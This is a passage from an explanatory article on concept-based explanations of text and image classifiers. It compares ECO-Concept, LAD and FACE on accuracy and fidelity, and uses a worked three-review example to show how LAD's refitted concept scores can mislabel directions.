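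ECO-Concept was as accurate as an ordinary RoBERTa classifier on film reviews, at 93.7%, and slightly more accurate on beer reviews, at 88.5% compared with 88.2%. On film reviews, 65% of its concepts had a clear meaning, compared with 35% for COCKATIEL. A language model judged whether the meanings were clear, using the same summary prompt as in ECO-Concept's training, which probably gave ECO-Concept an advantage. However, the odd-one-out test with people also favoured ECO-Concept on all seven datasets.

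This is good evidence that a text classifier can be accurate and have fairly clear concepts. But Sun and colleagues train a new classifier, so their result doesn't show that one can explain an existing classifier more clearly without losing fidelity. If the existing classifier relied on a pattern that GPT-4o couldn't describe, the new one would learn to avoid it. That may be desirable in a new product, but it would hide the problem from someone auditing the existing classifier.

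### Fixing the names before the decomposition

Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), the method in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, leaves the classifier unchanged. It has so far been an image method. A language model proposes 25 concepts for each class, such as "pointy ears" for cats, and CLIP estimates how strongly each one is present in each part of each picture. LAD uses these estimates as the concept scores S and learns only the directions:

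minimise ½‖A − S Wᵀ‖² subject to W ≥ 0

On 500 ImageNet classes, the classifier assigned the original label to the rebuilt activations essentially every time. LAD scored 0.973 on insertion, compared with 0.952 for *FACE*, which fits NMF to the classifier's outputs as well as its activations. FACE did better on deletion, scoring 0.939 to LAD's 0.902. The researchers attribute this gap to LAD's use of named concepts, because FACE can use any direction that affects the output, even one that nobody could name. On retinal photographs, though, LAD did better on deletion too, scoring 0.954 to FACE's 0.863.

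The names are less secure than this design suggests. To explain a new picture, LAD keeps the directions but calculates new scores that fit the activation best, without consulting CLIP. The three reviews show how this can go wrong. Suppose the prepared list contains "praise" and "music" but not "complaint", and only the third review mentions music. The fixed scores are then:

| Review | Activation | Praise | Music |
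|---|---|---|---|
| Praise only | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Complaint only | (0, 1, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| Both | (2, 2, 2) | 1 | 1 |

The best directions are (2, 1, 0) for "praise" and (0, 1, 2) for "music". The complaint-only review has no scores, so its rebuilt activation is zero and the squared error is 5, a correct sign that something is missing from the list. But when the method calculates new scores, that review gets a score of 1 on "music". This makes the fit perfect, but the explanation now attributes a complaint about the plot to music.

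No experiment with LAD had people judge whether the names fit the directions, so it's unclear how often they don't. Someone adapting the method to reviews could have a language model score each new sentence for the named concepts, then compare those scores with the ones that best fit the sentence's activation. A large difference for a concept would suggest that its direction no longer matches its name.
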